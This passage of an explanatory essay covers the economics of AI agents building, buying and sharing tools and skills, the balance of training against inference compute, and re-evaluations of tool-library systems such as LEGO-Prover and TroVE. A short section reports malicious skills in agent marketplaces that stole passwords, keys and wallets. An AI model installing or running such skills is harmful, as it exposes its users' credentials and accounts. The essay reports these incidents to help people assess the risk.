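An agent has similar overhead. Before it can use a conversion service, it has to find one, read the documentation and get permission to spend money. Suppose this takes 5,000 tokens, and the service then charges the equivalent of 600 tokens a file. Converting the files directly is cheapest for one or two files, using the service for three to 70, and writing a program for more than 70. Without the service, the program was worth writing for 14 or more files.

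Delegating to another model is more like employing someone, because the agent can give general instructions and settle the details as questions come up. But it has to explain and check the work each time, so delegation suits tasks that vary too much for a single program.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, list the costs that a fuller comparison of buying and building software should include. A buyer's costs are the price, connecting the product to existing systems, administering it and being locked in. A builder's costs are writing the software, verifying it, moving data into it, running it, maintaining it and the expected cost of its failures. Better agents may make software cheaper to write without making it cheaper to verify and maintain.

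In a 2026 survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much spending this replaced or how well the replacements work, and purchased software has risen as a share of US investment. Agents also make buying easier. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers used to buy ready-made bundles because connecting separate components was expensive, but agents can now do much of that work.

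### Dependence on a supplier

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explained why some purchases are riskier than others. An asset is *generic* if it can serve another customer when a deal ends, and *specific* if it loses much of its value outside the relationship it was made for. A buyer may choose among many bidders at the start, but once the two sides have invested in working together, neither can easily replace the other. Williamson therefore predicted that firms would buy generic goods on the market, and produce more for themselves as assets became more specific and disruptions more serious. By 2006, economists had run more than 800 tests of the theory, with broadly supportive results. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) applies the theory to software written with AI agents. It also lists how often a transaction recurs as a factor, just as the number of uses matters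 for a tool.

Suppose an agent uses a paid service to read scanned documents and has written dozens of scripts that depend on its output format. A rival charges the same price, but switching would take 200,000 tokens. If 1,000 documents remain, the current provider can raise its price by up to the equivalent of 200 tokens per document before switching becomes worthwhile. If the scripts had used a common format and switching took only 20,000 tokens, the limit would be 20 tokens per document. The common format may be less convenient, however. Williamson also noted that a less specialised design reduces dependence but may perform worse.

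### Which option to try first

Looking for a tool takes tokens and may turn up nothing, so a search is itself a risky investment. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a searcher facing several closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a reward x. The searcher can open as many boxes as they like but can keep only the best reward.

Each box has a *reservation value*, z. This is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between accepting it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, z is the value for which

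c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where E means the expected value. The searcher should always open the remaining box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each value depends only on its own box, so the searcher doesn't have to compare every possible order.

If a box contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, its reservation value is R − c/p. Suppose an agent has three ways to get a working conversion program, which would save it 100,000 tokens before subtracting the tokens used to get it.

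| Option | Tokens to try it | Chance of success | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the company's library | 1,000 | 20% | 95,000 |
| Search a public marketplace and test the result | 6,000 | 50% | 88,000 |
| Write the program | 40,000 | 80% | 50,000 |

The agent should try them in that order. It will spend 21,800 tokens on average, compared with 41,160 if it tries to write the program first and searches only if that fails. Either way, it has a 92% chance of ending up with a program. The library search comes first even though it would be the worst choice if the agent could try only one option, with an expected net gain of 19,000 tokens, compared with 44,000 for the marketplace and 40,000 for writing the program.

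When rewards differ, the rule favours long shots. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but would use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and will save 240 with probability 20% and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should research omega first, because its reservation value is about 58, against 56 for alpha. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha, 56.3 against 55.9.

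The rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. An agent that finds no conversion program in a large marketplace may have learned that the task is hard to automate, and should then be less confident that it can write one itself. Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that the original rule also doesn't cover cases where the payoff depends on all the rewards found. Many tasks are like this because they require several tools at once.

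### When to stop adding tools

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many existing tools to give an agent for a task. Other software ranks the tools by relevance, and the paper's method decides how many of the top-ranked ones the agent gets before it starts work. Each extra tool can add expense and delay, take up context and expose private data.

A set of tools is worth 1 if it includes everything the task requires and 0 if it doesn't. In both cases, λ times the total cost of the tools is subtracted, where λ converts cost into the same units as the value of a finished task. If λ is 0.12 and each tool costs 1, five tools are worth 0.4 if they are sufficient and −0.6 if they aren't.

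Ranking tools by relevance ignores their prices. Suppose that tools contribute separately to a task and λ, the weight on cost, is 0.2. A tool that adds 0.6 but costs 4 isn't worth having, because its cost counts as 0.8. A less relevant tool that adds 0.3 and costs 1 is worth having, because its cost counts as only 0.2. Judging tools one at a time can also be a mistake. If a task requires two more tools, the first adds nothing until the agent has the second.

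Feng and colleagues therefore compared the result of stopping at each point with the best result from any longer list. They could calculate the difference for past tasks because they knew which tools those tasks required. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict whether to stop, giving more weight to mistakes that would lose more. For a new task, the model is given the relevance scores, the costs and its position in the list, but not which tools the task requires.

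The tests used 1,343 tasks in five areas, with 67 retail tasks as the main test. With equal tool costs and λ at 0.12, the method had an average payoff of 0.400 on the retail tasks. The best fixed number of tools, five for every task, gave 0.300, and a simple cutoff on relevance scores gave 0.376, which was most of the method's improvement. Stopping at the best point with full knowledge of the required tools would have given 0.513. The method's lead over the simple cutoff was slightly larger when tool costs varied (0.331 against 0.302). Its gains over the best simple rule were smaller in three of the other areas. In the fourth, which had only 28 airline tasks, a cutoff on relevance per unit of cost did better than the method.

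Feng and colleagues also ran an agent on the retail tasks. Their method gave it an average of 4.4 of the seven tools for looking up information. It succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% with all seven tools, a difference that could be due to chance. Lacking a required tool did much more harm than having a few unnecessary ones. When the agent had exactly the required tools, removing one lowered its success rate from 67% to 24%. The method fixes the list of tools before any of them runs, so the agent can't add one after seeing a result. It also doesn't control how often the agent calls the tools it has.

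### Who pays for training

When a company pays for a skill, other companies may benefit too. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1994, first published in 1962) divides training into two types. *General training* is useful to many employers, as when a machinist trained in the army later works for an aircraft firm. *Specific training*, such as learning how a company is organised, is worth more to the employer that provides it than to others.

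In a competitive labour market, general training raises the wage that other firms would pay. The employer has to match that wage to keep the worker, so it gains nothing from the training and won't pay for it. Workers pay instead, by accepting lower wages while they train.

Purely specific training doesn't raise a worker's wage elsewhere, so the worker has little reason to pay for it alone. The firm can pay, but it loses its investment if the worker leaves. Becker expected the firm and the worker to share both the cost and the benefit, with the firm paying trained workers more than they could earn elsewhere so that they stay.

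Employers spend more on general training than this theory predicts. Loewenstein and Spletzer found in US survey data that employers often paid for outside courses that appeared to be general. *Beyond Becker* (1999) surveys theories that attribute such spending to imperfect labour markets. If workers can't easily get the full value of their training from another employer, the firm that trained them keeps part of the gain.

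An AI skill is a file, so a company doesn't lose it when a worker quits, and many agents can use copies of it at once. If only one company can use the skill, as with instructions for its slide styling, that company pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit until a new model or a new style makes the skill obsolete.

General skills are more of a problem. A worker's skill is hard to take, because nobody can use it without the worker's permission. Becker contrasts this with an innovation that a firm can neither patent nor keep secret, which competitors can use freely. They can use a published skill for filling in PDF forms just as freely. An agent also has no wage to give up in exchange for training, so whoever deploys it has to pay. A builder can keep the skill on its own servers and charge for each use, but customers then depend on the builder.

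### Sharing the fixed cost

Suppose a tool takes a million tokens to build and test, and over its lifetime saves each team in a company 200,000 tokens. Copying it takes no tokens.

| Teams using the tool | Fixed cost per team | Total saving after the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | −800,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 19,000,000 |

The company should build the tool if at least six teams will use it. But if the 100 users are separate businesses and the builder can't charge the others, the builder uses 800,000 more tokens than it saves, even though the tool would save the group 19 million. So none of them will build it without another reason to.

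A fee of 10,000 tokens from each of the other 99 businesses would bring in 990,000 tokens and make the tool worth building. The fee would also deter any business that expected to save less than 10,000 tokens, even though letting it use the tool would cost nothing.

The opposite problem can arise when a tool takes few tokens to build. If this tool took only 150,000 tokens, each of the 100 businesses would gain by making its own, and together they would use 15 million tokens on work that needed doing only once. Malo and colleagues note that commercial software avoids such duplication by spreading the cost of development over many customers.

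Open-source software is free to copy, yet many people write it, partly because it brings them reputation, jobs and customers. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, model what happens when AI agents, rather than human developers, choose and combine the packages. Agents make software easier to write, which encourages new packages. But people who work through an agent read less documentation and have less contact with the maintainers, who therefore earn less from each user. If maintainers earn only from direct contact with users, this loss outweighs the gain from easier development, and the number and average quality of shared packages fall.

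The creator of Tailwind CSS, a tool for styling web pages, reported that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though the tool was more popular than ever. This is only one business, and the prediction depends on how people use agents. Koren and colleagues find that more and better packages appear in a version of the model where only professional developers use AI and everyone else still uses packages directly.

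### The quality of public skills

Public collections of skills have grown quickly. One marketplace went from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later, according to figures that Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite in *Beyond Maliciousness*.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran automatic checks on 138,133 public skills and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Many of the defects are minor, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name. A more serious defect, found in 52.3% of skills, is a description that doesn't explain when to use the skill. Poor descriptions made a fairly small difference in a simple search test, where skills with sound descriptions came up first 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others.

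A skill may not help even if an agent can find it. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites a test of 49 public skills for software work, where 39 had no effect on the success rate and only seven improved it meaningfully. In another study it cites, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 51.2% of tasks with hand-picked skills, but on 40.1% when it had to find skills in a collection of 34,000.

If one public skill in seven is useful and testing each takes 30,000 tokens, finding a useful one takes 210,000 tokens on average. Many agents could write a skill with fewer tokens. A skill whose description closely matches the task should be useful more often than one time in seven, so the agent should read descriptions carefully before testing any skills.

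The agent may also have to maintain what it finds. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that skill authors often refine and complete their instructions, but that verification, recovery from failures and security remain underdeveloped.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108, or about one in 240. Suppose a security check takes 5,000 tokens and catches every malicious skill. At that rate, the check is worthwhile if installing a malicious skill would do more damage than the price of 1.2 million tokens, and stolen passwords could easily do that much.

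Skills that aren't malicious can be risky too, because they may direct an agent that has access to a user's files and accounts. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run commands on the user's computer and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the skills had a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The list only sets which tools the agent may use without asking the user, so it doesn't restrict the skill to those tools.

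A proper check therefore has to cover the instructions and scripts themselves. If every user does this separately, they repeat the same work, whereas a marketplace could check each version once for everyone who installs it.

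## Spending compute in advance, during the task, or later when it is cheaper

A language model is itself a shared tool. Its developer pays once to train it, and after that each answer costs only the computation of running the model, known as *inference*. For N answers,

total = training + N × inference

Training is a fixed cost, and inference is a cost per use. A developer can often reach the same quality by spending more on one and less on the other, and which mix is cheaper depends on N.

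Researchers usually estimate the computation needed for training and inference from the model's size. Training a model with P parameters (its weights) on D tokens takes about 6PD arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2P operations per token. Once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, inference has taken about as much computation as training did.

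The 2022 Chinchilla study found that the best model for a fixed amount of training compute uses roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter. It did not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. According to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Sardana and colleagues then argued that when this compute is included, it can be better to train a smaller model on more text.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a model half that size does equally well after training on two and a half times as much text. Training the smaller model takes 25% more computation, but running it takes half as much per token. The savings from running the smaller model equal the extra training computation after 2.1 trillion tokens of use, or 2.1 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each. A developer who expects fewer requests should train the larger model.

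When a kind of question is rare, spending more compute on each answer is often cheaper than training the model further. Suppose a company's model handles one kind of legal question badly. The company could fix this with $50,000 of further training, or by letting the model write out more reasoning each time, at 20 cents a question. Training is cheaper only if the company expects more than 250,000 such questions.

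### Small models that make many attempts

Extra attempts during a task take more compute with a large model than with a small one, so a developer who expects to use them should choose a smaller model than they otherwise would. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with the same amount of compute and gave each the same inference budget. That budget allowed one attempt at a question with a 901-million-parameter model, or 27 attempts with a 37-million-parameter model.

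On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, the 37-million-parameter model gave the right answer in at least one attempt on 49.9% of questions. The best model trained at about the Chinchilla ratio, with 455 million parameters, did so on 27.3%. For the same training compute, the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens and the larger one on about 9 billion. Small models with long training did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after further training on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it.

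On some tasks the win meant little, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. The scoring also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it suits work where a test can pick out the right answer, as with much code. Every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters. Commercial developers have nonetheless moved in the same direction for years, toward more training tokens per parameter. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 7B on about 860.

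Roberts and colleagues fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their results don't show how much inference compute could replace a given amount of training compute. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to work out how to split a single budget between the two. In this model, the developer should keep training until another unit of compute would improve the result equally whether spent on training or inference. If training also makes each later attempt more productive, the developer should train for longer than a calculation that ignores this effect would suggest.

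### How long a trained model stays in use

An AI developer also has to guess how many answers a model will produce before a better one replaces it. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a name in their code. A version that was among the most capable at launch lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. AI developers stopped serving versions after about 16 months.

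The market was growing so fast, however, that a small share of it could still be a lot of business. Among leading versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower. Whether use holds steady or falls matters for the half-sized model, which must process 2.1 trillion tokens to save as much compute as its extra training used. At a steady 50 billion tokens a week, it would process about 3.5 trillion in 16 months. If its traffic halved every twelve weeks, its total would never reach 0.9 trillion.

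The pace also varies with the type of work. On OpenRouter, leading versions lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but lost no share of translation. Buyers there can switch unusually easily, and Zhang, Zhang and Xu expect large companies with tested installations to switch more slowly.

### Computing before the question arrives

A model can do part of its work before anyone asks a question, if it already has the material. A company's manual or code is usually available long before the next question, and the model would otherwise be idle. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models read the material in advance and write down any conclusions that might be useful. The models then answered questions using these notes instead of the original material, with a smaller budget for reasoning.

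To test this, they split mathematics problems into a description and a question. In one description, Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A model can work out which stack sizes favour which player before it receives the question, which is how many sizes up to 2024 let Bob win.

On school-level and competition problems, models with notes prepared in advance matched the accuracy of models without them while using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived, not counting the tokens spent on the notes. More preparation also raised accuracy, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems, though on the school problems five sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

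Preparation is more likely to lower the total cost when more questions can use it. When Lin, Snell and colleagues asked ten questions about each description instead of one, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower. They assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it, because fast responses use hardware less efficiently.

Much of the result depends on that assumption. Suppose the notes take 5,000 tokens and cut the reasoning for each question from 500 tokens to 100. If all tokens cost the same, the notes pay for themselves on the 13th question. If tokens at question time cost ten times as much, the notes pay for themselves on the second. An agent running overnight on its usual paid service, with no discount for slower responses, pays the same price for all tokens and so needs 13 questions.

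The notes also have to cover what people ask. Lin, Snell and colleagues used a separate model to estimate how likely each question was, given the description, and sorted the questions into five groups by likelihood. Preparing helped more when the questions were more predictable. If only half the questions in the example benefit from the notes, it takes 25 questions instead of 13 to recover the cost of the notes at equal prices.

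With a large budget at question time, ordinary reasoning did slightly better than notes on the school problems, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. A trial on software changes showed the same pattern. Preparation saved up to about a third of the tokens at small budgets, but agents without it did better at large ones. That trial scored only whether agents edited the right files, not whether the code worked.

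### Waiting for a faster computer

Compute gets cheaper, so an agent or its user can also leave the work until later. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out when this helps in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a computation would take M months on today's machine and the researchers wait s months before buying one, they finish after

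s + M × 2^(−s/18)

months. Waiting shortens the total only if M is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For longer computations, the best wait is 26 × ln(M/26) months, which is the compounding formula for large goals with improvement that comes free. A computation of 41.2 months should start a year from now. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months sooner than if it had started at once.

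The researchers in this calculation have a fixed budget and can buy only one computer. Someone who rents by the hour, and can afford to keep renting, can start today and move the unfinished job to faster machines as they appear. Waiting never helps that person finish sooner, but it may save money. The calculation also assumes that Moore's law will continue, and *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation, warns that this law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

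### Waiting for a cheaper model

The price of AI has been falling much faster than computing speed was rising in 1999. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

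At that rate, Gottbrath and colleagues' threshold of 26 months would shrink to less than five. But few AI jobs take even that long, and the usual reason to wait is to save money. A job that costs $1 million today would cost about $7,000 less tomorrow. The daily saving shrinks as the price falls, so the user should wait until another day's delay would cost at least as much as it saves.

| Cost of each day's delay | Best wait | Price of the job by then | Total, including delay |
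|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | none | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $4,000 | 80 days | $569,000 | $890,000 |
| $2,000 | 179 days | $285,000 | $642,000 |
| $500 | 376 days | $71,000 | $259,000 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if a day's delay costs less than about 0.7% of the job's price, whatever the job's size. A $3 job gets two cents cheaper after a day, so an agent should do ordinary tasks right away.

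CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes how the neuroscience software consultancy used a model to read about 10,000 papers and find those that had reused shared datasets. This cost a little over $100 in August 2026. In March, the same level of capability would have cost several thousand dollars. The result was worth having but not urgent, and at the old price the consultancy could have analysed only a sample.

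#### Why the average may not apply

Epoch's 13-fold figure is an average of widely different rates. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold two years later. An agent therefore gains more by waiting when a job needs last month's best model than when an old, cheap model can already do it.

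Other researchers get lower averages. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On science questions, the rate ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest band of scores to 31-fold for the highest. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) looked at the whole market instead of only the cheapest model, and estimated that the list price of a token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Zhang, Zhang and Xu put the fall at about 70%.

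| Estimate | Fall per year | First day's saving on a $1 million job |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached score | 75-fold | $11,800 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | $7,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, average | 5- to 10-fold | $4,400 to $6,300 |
| Roodman and Bye, score reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | $4,200 |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | 3.3-fold | $3,300 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | $1,400 |

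A lower price per token may not make a finished task cheaper, because newer models may write more tokens to complete it. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's estimate. Someone planning a job needs to know the cost per task, so it is worth running a small sample of the job on each new model.

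Prices also fall unevenly. Existing models hardly change in price, and most of the decline comes when new ones are released. In Zhu's index, half of the fall between January 2025 and July 2026 happened in two months of 2025, and none happened in the last six months. CatalystNeuro's bill dropped steeply over much of the same period because the consultancy could switch to the cheapest model that was good enough. Waiting a day therefore usually saves nothing, but occasionally saves a great deal. In effect, the user is deciding whether to wait for the next release, and someone who can't change models has little reason to wait.

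Some jobs get more expensive over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A user who insists on the newest model for every job may therefore pay more over time. If half of a $1 million budget goes to people who check the results, only the other half gets cheaper, so the first day of waiting saves $3,500 instead of $7,000.

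### What new models do to old tools

Cheaper models reduce the value of tools that agents have already built. The conversion program saves 2,900 tokens a file, but if the price of those tokens falls 13-fold a year, so does the money it saves on each file. With that depreciation, saving the same number of tokens every month forever is worth only about 5.2 times the first month's saving. An agent with two files a month would save about 30,000 tokens at today's prices, less than the 40,000 it takes to write the program, even if the file format never changed. With three files a month, it would save 45,000.

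Waiting to write the program doesn't help the agent that handles two files a month, because the saving on each file shrinks as fast as the cost of writing the program.

A better model can also make a tool unnecessary by lacking the weakness the tool was meant to fix. Anthropic gave an example in an article on the *harness*, or surrounding software, that its engineers use when Claude builds whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed close to the limit of its context window, so the harness periodically replaced the agent with a fresh one that had written handover notes. These restarts took extra tokens and time. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit, so an engineer removed the restarts. The harness also divided the work into short stages, each with its own agreed tests. The engineer removed these too, because Opus 4.6 could keep a long job coherent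 without them.

The planning agent was still useful, because without it the model built less ambitious applications. A separate testing agent was still worth using on work at the edge of what Opus 4.6 could do, but not on work the model now did reliably. The engineer first removed too many parts at once, which hurt performance, and then removed them one at a time. This is one engineer's experience, judged partly by eye, but it gives a workable method, which is to try the job without each tool in turn when a new model arrives.

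Anthropic explains in *Scaling Managed Agents* that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a research description from the University of Washington, reports that improvements made for one model often help less, stop helping or even do harm with a newer one. A better model still can't guess a company's slide styling or the layout of a private database, so a skill that supplies such facts should outlast one that corrects a model's habits.

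### When better models make tools more worthwhile

New models can also build tools better and with fewer tokens, which favours investment. If every token simply becomes cheaper by the same factor, the break-even number for a new tool doesn't move at all, because the fixed cost and the saving fall together. It moves when a model improves more at one kind of work than the other. For the conversion program, with the cost per use still at 100 tokens, the possibilities look like this:

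| Model | Tokens to convert a file directly | Tokens to write the program | File that repays the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3,000 | 40,000 | 14th |
| Better at converting | 300 | 40,000 | 200th |
| Better at programming | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4th |
| Better at both | 300 | 4,000 | 20th |

In Cai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 succeeded at making tools where GPT-3.5 failed, which is some evidence that stronger models make better tools. But the break-even number depends on whether tool-making improves faster than direct work from one generation to the next, and comparing two models on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show that.

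More capable models also make new kinds of tool possible. According to Anthropic's article, the useful combinations of parts in a harness change as models improve, but don't become fewer. While removing the old stages, the engineer added instructions for building a working agent into each application and adjusted them over several rounds. In *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, a blog post drawing on more than 1,000 unattended sessions, Bob (2026) agrees that each new model makes some parts unnecessary and creates openings for others.

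Lower prices can also lead people to give models work that they couldn't afford before. CatalystNeuro expects total spending on AI to rise for this reason. Suppose reading a paper cost 30 cents in March and 1 cent in August, and a script for removing irrelevant pages halves the cost. The script would have saved $45 on a sample of 300 papers in March and would save $50 on all 10,000 in August, because the larger volume makes up for the lower price.

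## What happens when AI agents build tools and skills

Tools are worth building if an agent uses them often enough and would have achieved less by spending the same tokens without them. Early developers of tool libraries mostly reported how many problems their agents solved, which doesn't establish either condition. Other researchers later counted how often the agents reused their tools, and compared them with agents that had the same amount of compute but no library. In these tests, the gains of two well-known systems nearly vanished. Skills that agents wrote for themselves in 2026 have had mixed results.

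### The first tool libraries

In Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, a language model proposes harder and harder tasks. Jiang and colleagues explain that when the agent succeeds at a new task, the code that worked becomes a candidate skill, which the agent can store and retrieve for later tasks. Minecraft suits this approach because a player has to gather wood and make tools over and over.

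CREATOR, a system that solves problems by writing code, has the model write a general tool first and then call it with the details of the problem. According to *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), CREATOR's developers suggested that this helps by separating abstract reasoning from the details of the case. If so, a tool can help with the problem it was written for even if the agent never uses it again.

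TroVE builds a library of Python functions while it works through a long series of maths problems without an answer key. For each problem, a language model writes 15 programs: five that ignore the library, five that create a new function, and five that use a function already in the library. TroVE runs all 15 and takes the most common answer. It puts the whole library into the prompt, so there is no search step, and prunes the library periodically. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the TroVE paper reports 20% correct answers, compared with 12% for the same model without a library.

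LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its library contains *lemmas*, small proved results that can be used in larger proofs. One component, the Prover, breaks a proof into steps, retrieves lemmas with a similar meaning and writes the formal proof. Meanwhile, the Evolver tries to prove lemmas that the Prover has requested and to make existing ones more useful. The LEGO-Prover paper reports a success rate of 45.5% on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, or 50% when starting from human-written proofs. It reports 38.5% for Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a simpler system that asks a model for the formal proof directly.

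### How often the agents reused their tools

In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si looked for reused lemmas in LEGO-Prover's published records of 495 successful proofs from four test runs. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to these proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. To allow for edits, they also counted any lemma whose name appeared in more than one proof, which raised the total to six.

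TroVE's developers had not released such records, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system on 3,201 MATH problems. It ended up with only 15 functions of its own. Two of them contributed to correct answers on later problems. A test for perfect squares did so once, and a test for prime numbers did so twice. The problems may have been too varied for a library to help, since standard Python packages already cover most of what they have in common.

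The researchers then prevented reuse. They gave each of 12 LEGO-Prover problems its own library, so that problems couldn't share lemmas, and the system solved one fewer problem. This is weak evidence, because 12 problems offer few chances for reuse. With TroVE, they replaced the five programs that used the library with five that didn't. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry.

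Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the two systems' gains came from other features. LEGO-Prover retries lemmas that Isabelle has rejected, a form of *self-correction*. TroVE takes a majority vote among many answers, called *self-consistency*. An agent can do either without keeping a library.

### The same compute without a library

The original comparisons were also flawed in giving LEGO-Prover and the simpler system the same number of attempts at a proof. An attempt by LEGO-Prover takes far more compute, partly because the Evolver runs alongside the Prover.

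An agent without a library can spend the compute a library would use on more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of six will succeed about 26% of the time. This gain depends on having a checker, such as Isabelle, that can recognise a correct proof. A system that uses a library and takes six times as much compute per attempt is therefore worth using only if each attempt succeeds more than 26% of the time. Comparing single attempts without accounting for compute would count any success rate above 5% as an improvement.

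A comparison at equal compute can also underrate a library if the test is too short. If an agent will keep using its lemmas for years, the test should not count all the compute used to build them against the first few hundred problems. But this matters only if later use is likely, and LEGO-Prover's records showed little sign of it.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) estimated compute from the price of model calls. With GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, an attempt by LEGO-Prover took about six times as much compute as one by the simpler system, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, and with the reasoning model o3-mini it took 14 times as much. The compute for 100 attempts by Draft, Sketch, and Prove with GPT-4o-mini was enough for only 17 by LEGO-Prover.

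| Model and share of the test set | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover was ahead of the simpler system with the two stronger models when both systems had the same number of attempts. With the same compute, its only remaining lead was 0.7 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. To check whether LEGO-Prover's library needed longer to become useful, the researchers also ran the simpler system until it had used as much compute as a full LEGO-Prover run. The simpler system stayed well ahead with GPT-4o-mini and about level with GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't afford to finish the comparison with o3-mini.

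The models could use a retrieved lemma. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained one word for word. But no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems. The researchers also looked for looser copying, such as a lemma with a few symbols changed. Retrieved lemmas were more likely than other lemmas to resemble parts of one proof, but no more likely to resemble parts of two. LEGO-Prover's lemmas were probably too specific to help more than once.

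Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, made the same kind of comparison for TroVE. When they let the system without a library write 15 programs per problem, as TroVE does, its accuracy rose from the reported 12% to 24%. TroVE scored 22% when they reran it. They then fixed a mistake in TroVE's code, which had picked one answer from each group of five programs and voted among those three answers instead of among all 15. The fix raised TroVE's accuracy to 25%, a one-point lead that could be due to chance.

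Majority voting still helps, but it helps just as much without a library. Better ways of choosing an answer would have made far more difference than the library did. If a perfect judge had picked the right answer whenever at least one program produced it, TroVE would have scored 44% and the system without a library 43%.

8% of the problems were solved only by programs that created a new function, compared with 4% solved only by programs that used the library. This fits CREATOR's idea that writing a general tool can help with the problem at hand.

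### Skills written by people and by agents

These experiments used models that are now old and tested short functions or lemmas for problems with little in common. Skills for office and technical work contain more guidance, and people have written many of them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these skills help. Agents attempted each of 87 tasks with and without a human-written skill, and a program checked the results. In a third condition, three agents used skills they had written themselves.

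| Agent and model | No skill | Human-written skill | Agent-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
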